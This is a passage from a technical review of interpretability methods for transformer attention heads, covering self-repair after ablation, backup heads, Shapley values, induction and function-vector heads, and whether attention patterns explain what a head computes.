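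The feed-forward layers may have been cancelling part of the head's output in the intact model, rather than repairing the damage from its removal. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later layer always cancels 70% of that. The head's net contribution is then 0.6, and removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6 because the cancellation disappears too. If the later layer cancelled everything, the head would have no effect on the answer even in the intact model. A head with a perfect backup would also have a total effect of zero, but it would supply the answer whenever it wasn't ablated.

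### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the right token's logit that the head's own direct effect doesn't account for:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

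If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can be negative for a helpful head, which means later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, and it was common in early layers.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" examines models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average and varied a great deal from token to token. For some heads with a sizable direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. The paper presents the incompleteness as somewhat reassuring, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and should still stand out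 after losing a good part of their scores. Borderline heads, however, could be misclassified by a cutoff.

Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

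$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Ablating one head in a small Pythia model shortened the stream on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on every token with zero ablation.

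Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the running example, rescaling can't make up for the missing head, because the names are tied without it and rescaling keeps them tied.

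They traced another part to individual neurons in late feed-forward layers. Many of the neurons that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the head was ablated. In a Llama model, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the compensating neurons changed from text to text, so someone looking for a head's "backup" may find a different one on every prompt. For one Pythia head, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

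### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A perfect backup is invisible to any method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a backup and an idle head with the same activations, the same gradients and the same ablation effect of zero. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's effect twice, before and after removing a chosen set *S* of main heads, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

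$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone})$$

𝓔 measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the running example, lowering the logit difference by 2.0 gives 0.881 × 0.119 × 2.0² = 0.42. If B is a backup for A, B scores 0.42 − 0 = 0.42, while an idle head scores 0.

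Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. The table shows how well several rankings recovered the eight known backups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| What the ranking measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | 0.603 |
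| Best of the gradient scores on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |

The high AUC doesn't mean that the top eight heads were all known backups. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557. The result does seem specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the AUC averaged 0.40.

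The test also favors the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after the same removal. A freezing experiment provides more independent evidence. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the outputs of the eight heads they had ranked highest at their values from the intact model, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. The top-ranked heads were therefore changing their outputs in a way that kept the answer right.

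That second experiment is necessary because a head's effect can grow even if the head wasn't dormant. If A and B are redundant, B's effect also grows from 0 to 0.42 when A is removed, although B writes what it wrote before.

Outside this well-studied circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much repair each head actually provided, for four kinds of head and twelve sets of prompts. The correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve sets but averaged only 0.12. The method also needs a set of main heads to start from, so it can't find two heads that mask each other's effects unless someone already suspects one of them.

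### Opposition that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent repair is a response the model makes all the time. Suppose one later component switches on when a signal disappears, and another always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Deleting the signal makes both contribute more to the answer, so a single ablation can't distinguish them. Reducing the signal in steps can, because the first should stay off until the signal is weak, while the second's contribution should change linearly.

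They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a "dose" *λ* of their normal signal:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

Here *m* is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. At *λ* = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it doesn't distinguish the statements, and at −1 it has the value for the other statement. At each dose, they measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the verdict, and fitted a line:

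$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half doses, typically to within 9% of the component's range. The size of the slope was related to how well the neuron's output aligned with what the later component reads, and they could calculate this alignment from the weights alone. These results are hard to explain with a switch.

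On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation all cause some rescaling, but the amount depends on the data, so the amount of "repair" will vary between prompts and between methods. That would explain part of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with another natural one need not shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

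They also tested the sentence about the drink in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. A head with a negative slope can still favor the right answer in the intact model. For example, a head with an own value of 1.7 and a slope of −1.1 would contribute 0.6 normally and 1.7 with the signal gone. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the backup name movers as a group behave roughly this way, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. They seem to favor the right answer throughout and to contribute more in proportion to what is missing.

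Layers can oppose each other even in models that haven't been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, neighboring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means no relation and −1 means exact opposition). The pattern develops during pretraining, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this can't explain its backup name movers.

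Ahmad and colleagues studied mostly neurons, on one task and at one position in the text. They tested the straight-line relationship only for signals within their natural range, and the response leveled off beyond it. Their results don't rule out a component that switches on only after more drastic damage.

### Removing heads together

Joint ablation is the most direct way to detect redundancy. If removing two heads together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, the heads may be substitutes. If it does less, they may be steps in one process, like a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for three pairs of heads, where each pair contributes 2.0 in total.

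| Pair of heads | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.283 |
| Both are needed | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.283 |
| Each adds 1.0 independently | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.566 | 0.283 |

Ablating the independent heads together also raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects (0.566 against 0.372), but only because the loss curve steepens. The heads would show no interaction if the effects were measured in logit differences, so it is safer to check for redundancy on that scale.

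In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a model with 51 million parameters had to recall a codeword stated earlier in a story. Removing four first-layer heads that attended strongly to the codeword ruined accuracy when they were removed together, but removing them one at a time did much less damage.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
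| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |

The separate drops add up to 0.366, about half of the joint drop of 0.692. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* interprets this as redundancy, which is plausible given how similarly the heads attend. But accuracy exaggerates such gaps because it doesn't register small losses of margin. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a far larger gap on two tasks of rearranging sequences, where removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage that their separate removals predicted.

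The effects of removing heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of removing them together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) separately removed five induction heads, the other heads in their "community", and the whole community. In the four models where removing the five heads alone mattered, the first two effects added up to well over the third, as they would if the heads depended on one another.

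Joint ablation is difficult because heads can be combined in so many ways. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible sets of heads. Conditional co-ablation needs only 284 evaluations to rank the 141 candidates because it fixes one of the sets in advance.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid having to choose a set. The idea is to start with every head off, switch them on in a random order, and record how much performance improves when head *h* comes on. The Shapley value is the average improvement over all orders:

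$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\left[ V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A) \right]$$

Here *A* is the set of heads already on, and *V* is the model's performance. A head with a substitute gets credit for the orders in which it comes on before the substitute, so each of the two interchangeable heads scores 0.283 instead of 0. But all three pairs in the first table get the same values, so Shapley values divide the credit fairly but don't show whether the heads are substitutes, partners or independent.

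An exact calculation would need every possible set of heads, so researchers sample. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, ignored sets with fewer than half the heads on, and stopped sampling a head once they were confident it wasn't harmful. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) stops once the sign of a head's value is clear. These shortcuts are sensible for finding harmful heads, but they make the size of a value less reliable. Leaving out the smaller sets also weakens the method's main advantage here, since a head with several substitutes will nearly always have at least one of them on in the sets that remain.

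### When removing a head helps

Some heads have negative scores, which means the model performs better without them. Held and Yang looked for such heads in a multilingual model with 144 heads. They had trained it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 15 languages, they removed between four and nine heads without retraining, and accuracy rose significantly in 12 of the languages. It rose from 84.1% to 85.1% in English and from 73.5% to 77.2% in Chinese. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered accuracy.

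The removed heads were harmful for a particular language and task. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili but a strongly negative value for the other 14 languages, so a method that averaged over languages would have marked it for deletion. Averaging can also hide a unit's effects within a single dataset. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) found units that helped a lot on some inputs and hurt a lot on others, which can leave an average near zero.

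Even a large gain may depend little on which heads are removed. When Held and Yang removed the 18 heads with negative values, accuracy at labeling parts of speech in Chinese rose from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 heads at random also raised it, to 55.3%. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a few heads from either end of a Shapley-style ranking made a model more accurate, even when those heads had the most positive values. Performance collapsed once more than a certain number of heads were removed.

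A negative score can also come from the choice of metric. L10H7, the GPT-2 head that suppresses copying, lowers the logit of "Mary" in the sentence about the drink, yet it improves predictions on ordinary text. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on such sentences for up to 100 passes through the data, which raised its average logit difference to 26.8. Heads like this one grew stronger, although the training should have weakened them if they were simply a flaw in how the model does the task. One possible reason is that a head that suppresses whatever the model is about to predict does so more strongly as the prediction becomes more confident.

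Finally, a model can more than compensate for an ablated head. Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which a head directly raised the correct token's logit, but removing the head raised it further. In one small Pythia model, this happened with a head in the last layer, so no later head or neuron could have caused the increase. Zeroing the head had reduced the norm of the residual stream so much that the final LayerNorm's rescaling more than made up for the head's missing contribution.

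## Whether a large effect shows which computation the head performs

Suppose switching off a head ruins a model's ability to copy repeated text. If the ablation is sound, with a sensible replacement, fresh examples and matched controls, this shows that the model needs the head's output on these prompts. It does not show that the head copies repeated text, because many computations could produce that output, and some of them have little to do with copying.

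### Two rules with the same score

Two hypothetical models differ in a single head. In the first model, the head attends to the previous token, while in the second it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as an induction head does. Each head raises the logit of the word it attends to by 2.0. Without the head, either model gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits.

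A researcher tests both heads on prompts like "John Dear Mary Dear", where the right answer is "Mary" because "Mary" followed the earlier "Dear". "Mary" is also the previous token, so both heads read it and both score 0.566. Reordering the words to "Dear Mary John Dear" separates the two rules, because the previous token is now "John" while the right answer is still "Mary".

| Prompt | Rule | Word read | Loss with the head | Loss without it | Ablation score |
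|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Dear Mary Dear | Previous token | Mary | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.566 |
| John Dear Mary Dear | Earlier match | Mary | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.566 |
| Dear Mary John Dear | Previous token | John | 2.127 | 0.693 | −1.434 |
| Dear Mary John Dear | Earlier match | Mary | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.566 |

Ablation does distinguish the heads on the second prompt, but a researcher must already have both rules in mind to think of that prompt. If a tenth of the prompts in a dataset were of the second kind, the previous-token head would have an average score of 0.366. That average would make the head look somewhat less important without revealing that it follows a different rule.

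L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 small are a real pair of this kind. Both behave like induction heads on text that repeats long stretches. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on natural examples of the form A B C … A B, where C should come next. The researchers replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched. L5H1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. L5H1 therefore seems to need at least two matching tokens, and L5H5 mostly needs one. A test that used only long repetitions would miss this difference.

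The effect of an ablation can also change between datasets on which the intact model seems to follow the same rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, checking whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses always gave the same answer as checking whether it was properly nested. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which the researchers kept for testing. When they forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on strings like those in the training data fell by 0.6% on average. Accuracy on the strings where the rules disagree changed substantially, and in some models it improved. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

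### Other reasons for a large effect

A head can be indispensable because a later head depends on it, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that ablating two previous-token heads reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy to near zero. Someone who saw only that result might credit those two heads with the whole ability.

Other measurements can separate heads that work in sequence like this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what would be predicted from the types of token and how often they occur together. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom.

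A head can also make a correct answer more likely by suppressing a competing one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studies prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, for example by putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. GPT-2 small usually repeats the false statement and gives the true answer only 4.13% of the time. Ablating L10H7 and L11H10 together lowered that to 0.65%. Both heads attend mainly to the false word and make it less likely, which gives the true one a better chance. McDougall and colleagues identified L10H7 as a head that suppresses copying, and L11H10 acts similarly. The drop alone could be mistaken for evidence that the two heads retrieve facts.

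Some heads help the model give the right kind of answer without helping it choose among answers of that kind. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2.0 each, and without it the two names are tied with one other word. Removing the head leaves the logit difference between the names unchanged, but raises the loss on "Mary" by 0.340 nats because the third word is now as likely as either name.

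In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) conclude that when a model classifies text, induction heads mainly help it recognize which labels are available. They gave models eight labeled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and then a new case. They measured how strongly each head's output pointed toward the set of possible labels, and separately how much it favored the right label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% on the first measure, but only around the top 50% on the second.

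A model that has lost the answer format can appear to have lost the ability to reason. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for heads that help a small Qwen model solve word problems step by step. When they zeroed the heads they had selected, accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%, compared with 37.50% when they zeroed random heads. Some of the failed outputs never reached the phrase "The answer is", some gave the answer to the worked example in the prompt, and others contained corrupted numbers. The researchers therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several overlapping ways, and don't claim to have isolated a reasoning circuit.

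Their controls give another reason for caution. They also selected heads by how much the output changed when they inserted random activations, which should find heads sensitive to any disturbance. Zeroing one such set lowered accuracy to 12.50%, which differs from 0% by only four of the 32 problems.

A head may do several unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* inspects the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small and finds only 14 of 144 heads whose top features are all closely related. It estimates that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Because this estimate depends on human judgment, the paper also checks one case by ablation. Ablating L10H2 had a larger effect than ablating any other head in its layer, both on copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and on completing web addresses, so either test alone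 would have supported an incomplete description of the head.

These explanations can overlap with each other and with those from earlier sections, for example that zero ablation removes a constant output, or that the five heads Huang selected might be generally useful.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The largest dispute of this kind concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argued, partly from ablations, that induction heads drive it. Later researchers proposed another mechanism, in which certain heads write a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", such a head would write a vector representing something like "give the opposite", and later layers would act on it.

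Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The induction score was a version of the prefix-matching score, measured on 50 random tokens repeated once. The function-vector score comes from patching:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly.
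2. Make new prompts for the same task, but shuffle the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrate it.
3. Insert the average output into a shuffled prompt and see how much more likely the right answer becomes.

In symbols, for a task *t* with right answer *y*,

$$\text{score}_h = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p};\ h := \bar{h}_t\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

where *p̃* is the shuffled prompt and *h̄<sub>t</sub>* is the head's average output on the correct ones.

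They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with averages, removing between 1% and 20% of all heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. None of these tasks had contributed to the function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, so researchers who tested only induction heads could have concluded that these heads carry out in-context learning.

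That conclusion would have depended on heads that score highly on both measures. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score, so removing more induction heads also meant removing more function-vector heads.

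Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but when they removed one kind of head, they kept the top 2% of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm.

The result also depends on what "in-context learning" means. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Both studies could therefore be right about their own measurements, and they disagreed partly because they used the same name for two different abilities.

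A later comparison suggests that which kind of head matters more also depends on how a model is built and trained. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. But in the grown and looped models, removing induction heads did more damage to predictions later in the text, eventually exceeding the damage from removing function-vector heads.

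Yin and Steinhardt's comparison isn't quite even, because the function-vector score measures how a head's output affects answers on prompts with examples, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing guards against chance, but a head selected for its effect on answers in some tasks will probably affect answers in others. The experiment is good evidence that matching earlier tokens is not what makes a head important for learning from examples, but weaker evidence of how function-vector heads work out the task.

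Yin and Steinhardt provide some separate evidence about what those heads write. They added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads for a given task and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts. This restored most of the accuracy in most of the models, as expected if the outputs identify the task.

The training history makes the labels even harder to interpret. In seven Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head that ended up as an induction head had a high function-vector score earlier in training.

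Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone, which heads stop doing once they have learned something more useful. The second is that a function-vector head may keep doing induction along with other jobs, and its induction score may fall only because its attention is now divided. They think the second explanation fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores. But they counted any score outside the top 2% as low, so many of those heads may still have been doing some induction. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

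Conversely, removing a head that follows a clear rule can have little effect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing five induction heads from each model reduced the benefit it got from repetition in random text by between 3.6% and 63.7%.

### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

Researchers often support a role claim with more than one kind of evidence, which seems safer than relying on ablation alone. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether several kinds together are enough. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of question, about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It separates four properties of a head:

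- **Necessity:** zeroing the head makes the right answer less likely.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the question asked for.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after the head is zeroed, restoring its original output at some positions undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

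Of these, only the last tests whether the head's output encodes the operation. If the output causes the rest of the model to add, moving it into a subtraction question should produce the sum. Other things could also raise the probability of the sum, so Quirke compared the result with several controls. In one, the two prompts require the same operation but differ in other ways. In another, they share an answer but require different operations. A third uses random changes of the same size.

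The clearest case was Qwen's handling of clock times, on questions such as what time it is three hours after 2:00. The five heads Quirke chose seemed specific to the task, and the most selective, L0H0, passed the repair test.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero the five heads | Right answer loses 1.875 nats on time questions, and at most 0.486 on any other kind |
| Restore L0H0 throughout the question | Repairs 82% of the damage |
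| Restore L0H0 throughout the answer | Repairs 6% of the damage |
| Move L0H0's output from an addition question to a subtraction question | Answer to the addition question gains 1.209 nats |
| Move it between two questions that ask for the same operation | Answer to the source question gains 1.338 nats |

The gain of 1.209 nats is weak evidence that L0H0 carries the instruction to add, because the answer to the source question gained even more when the operation stayed the same (last row). Moving the head's output also raised the probability of wrong answers and of answers in impossible formats. Quirke concludes that the head carries general information about the prompt, which the model needs in order to answer but which doesn't specify the operation.

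The other heads failed in different ways. Quirke repaired all the damage from ablating L0H5 in Llama 3 on questions about digits by restoring the head throughout the question, but moving its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001. L25H12 in Mistral gave almost the same results on dates. In one comparison task, moving a head's output made the source answer less likely. Quirke's main comparison included eight heads or groups of heads that worked mostly during the question, and none passed the transfer test.

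Decodability was also weak evidence. A classifier could identify the kind of question from the outputs of the selected groups with 76 to 93% accuracy, but it did as well or better with outputs from random heads in the same layers. Since the information is widely available, finding it in a head that matters doesn't show that the head matters because of it.

A failed transfer means little unless the method can succeed when there is something to find. Quirke tried two positive controls:

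- In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect.
- Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result, from three random starting points. One of the three models stored the choice of operation compactly in the residual stream. Changing that state made the model perform the other operation 94% of the time, against 33% for the best random change. The other two models had no such compact state, so they could not test the method.

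Neither control matches the main experiment, in which a few attention heads of a large model have to override an explicit instruction. Quirke therefore claims only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish that the heads have a transferable operation, not that they lack one.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type in fixed templates. Most of the head results are point estimates without confidence intervals. A follow-up used Qwen and problems such as (7 + 2) × 3, where a direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction. Adding that direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials each way. That rules out a success rate above about 11%, though one of the two switches barely affected the model.

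Transfer also tests for only one role, in which a head's output specifies which operation the model should perform. The induction head from the start of this section follows a definite rule, but that rule is in the head's weights, so moving its output into another prompt would carry over the word "Mary" without the rule that selected it. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against that one role, but it doesn't show that the head performs no specific computation.

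### How far contrasting tasks can narrow the candidates

People who rely on ablation can reply that these objections apply only to a single score on a single task. Selective deficits and contrastive gating provide stronger evidence, because each new task rules out the roles that would cause a different pattern of damage. For example, removing a head that supports the answer format should harm every task that uses the format.

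The best example is *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, in which Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how models copy words made of several tokens. They proposed that some heads copy one token at a time and others copy whole words by their meaning. To find the second kind, they looked for heads whose output raises the probability of the token after next. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written the "w" of "waxwing" is probably copying the whole word.

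They ablated the top heads of each kind and tested the models on lists. Every prompt gave ten words followed by a second list, which repeated the words, translated them or gave their synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, the damage ran in opposite directions:

| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Word-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
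| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

A general loss of format can't explain the opposite deficits, because all the tasks use the same list format. English copying survived both ablations, as expected if either route is enough. The errors also fit this explanation, as when Llama 3 8B, with 32 token-copying heads removed, copied a Python loop as different code that does the same thing. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

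However, a head can appear more selective in an initial screen than in a larger test. In Quirke's initial screen, removing L23H12 from Qwen lowered the log-probability of right answers to arithmetic questions by 0.258 nats, much more than for any other kind of question. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic questions, removing the head turned 9.2% of answers from right to wrong, but it also turned as many as 10.0% of answers to other kinds of question wrong, mostly questions about times. Restoring the head only while the model was answering repaired all of the damage on arithmetic. Quirke interprets the head as supporting the final answer, whatever computation came before.

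Even a selective deficit can be consistent with more than one role for the head. Feucht and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads also significantly impaired tasks that go beyond verbatim copying. A translation could fail because the model has lost the word's meaning or because it has lost the instruction to translate. Both explanations predict that the model would do worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense.

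To separate them, the researchers moved the outputs of each group of heads between translation prompts. When they took the word-copying heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" and put them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, the model answered with the Chinese for "child", so the change affected the meaning but not the target language. Moving the function-vector heads' outputs changed the target language instead. With outputs from a French-to-English prompt, a model that should have translated a German word into Russian translated it into English.

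These transfers succeeded where Quirke's failed, perhaps partly because of the number of heads moved. The word-copying transfer worked best with about 80 heads at once, while Quirke tested only one to five. A word or an output language may also be easier to move than an arithmetic operation.

The results are for groups of heads, and the groups overlap. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the highest-scoring word-copying head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head. Ablating that head alone could therefore ruin a translation by removing the meaning, the instruction or both.

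## Whether a readable pattern shows what the head does

Heads with the same attention pattern can do very different things. If a head attends to "Mary" whenever the model is about to write "Mary", the conclusion that it copies names needs as much testing as one drawn from an ablation score. Each head in the table puts a weight of 0.8 on "Mary". Apart from the backup in the last row, the rest of the model gives the two names equal scores.

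| What happens after the head attends to "Mary" | Head's direct effect on the logit difference | Ablation score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the name | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| It writes almost nothing, because the value vector at "Mary" is tiny | 0 | 0 |
| It lowers the logit of the name | −2.0 | −1.434 |
| It copies the name, but a later layer cancels the result | 2.0 | 0 |
| It copies the name, and a backup does so if the head is removed | 2.0 | 0 |

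An attention plot would look the same for all five. The third row has a real counterpart in GPT-2 small, where two heads that lower the model's score for the correct name attend to names much as the name mover heads do.

The position a head attends to can also hold information from elsewhere in the text. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Feucht and colleagues found that when the model was about to copy this word, heads that copy single tokens attended to "window", while heads that copy whole words attended to "ane". By the middle layers, models tend to store the meaning of a whole word at its last token, so someone who took the attention pattern literally would wrongly conclude that the word-copying heads were copying just "ane".

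### Attention to the first token

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text. This often means that they are idle, since their weights have to sum to one even when there is nothing to read. The first position is a convenient resting place in models that begin every text with the same start token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the vector at the first position is identical in every text, at every layer. A head that reads it gets no information about the text. If *c* is what the head would write after reading only the start token, its output is

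$$h_i = A_{i1}\,c + W_O \sum_{j>1} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

When *c* is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing when it attends to the first token. When *c* is large, the head adds nearly the same vector every time it attends there, so zeroing the head's output could do far more damage than replacing it with its average.

Feucht and colleagues correct for idle attention by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on the start token and 0.1 on "Mary", and the value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3.0. The products are 0.09 and 0.30, so the start token's share falls from 90% to 23% and the share for "Mary" rises from 10% to 77%. The correction leaves out the output matrix, so it can't show whether the head raises or lowers the logit of "Mary".

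Averages over many tokens can also mislead. An induction head has nothing to match on most tokens of ordinary text, and the rule Adam Scherlis tested for one such head included attention to the first token as well as to matches. A head like this could look inactive on average but still be essential whenever text repeats.

### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights show before they began ablating transformer heads. Many language classifiers at the time were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector, or hidden state, for each word. An attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and papers often used a heat map of the weights to explain the model's decision.

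Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on deleting the word. For movie reviews, the rank correlation with the gradient measure averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspected that attention was misleading in the recurrent network because each hidden state could contain information from all the other words.

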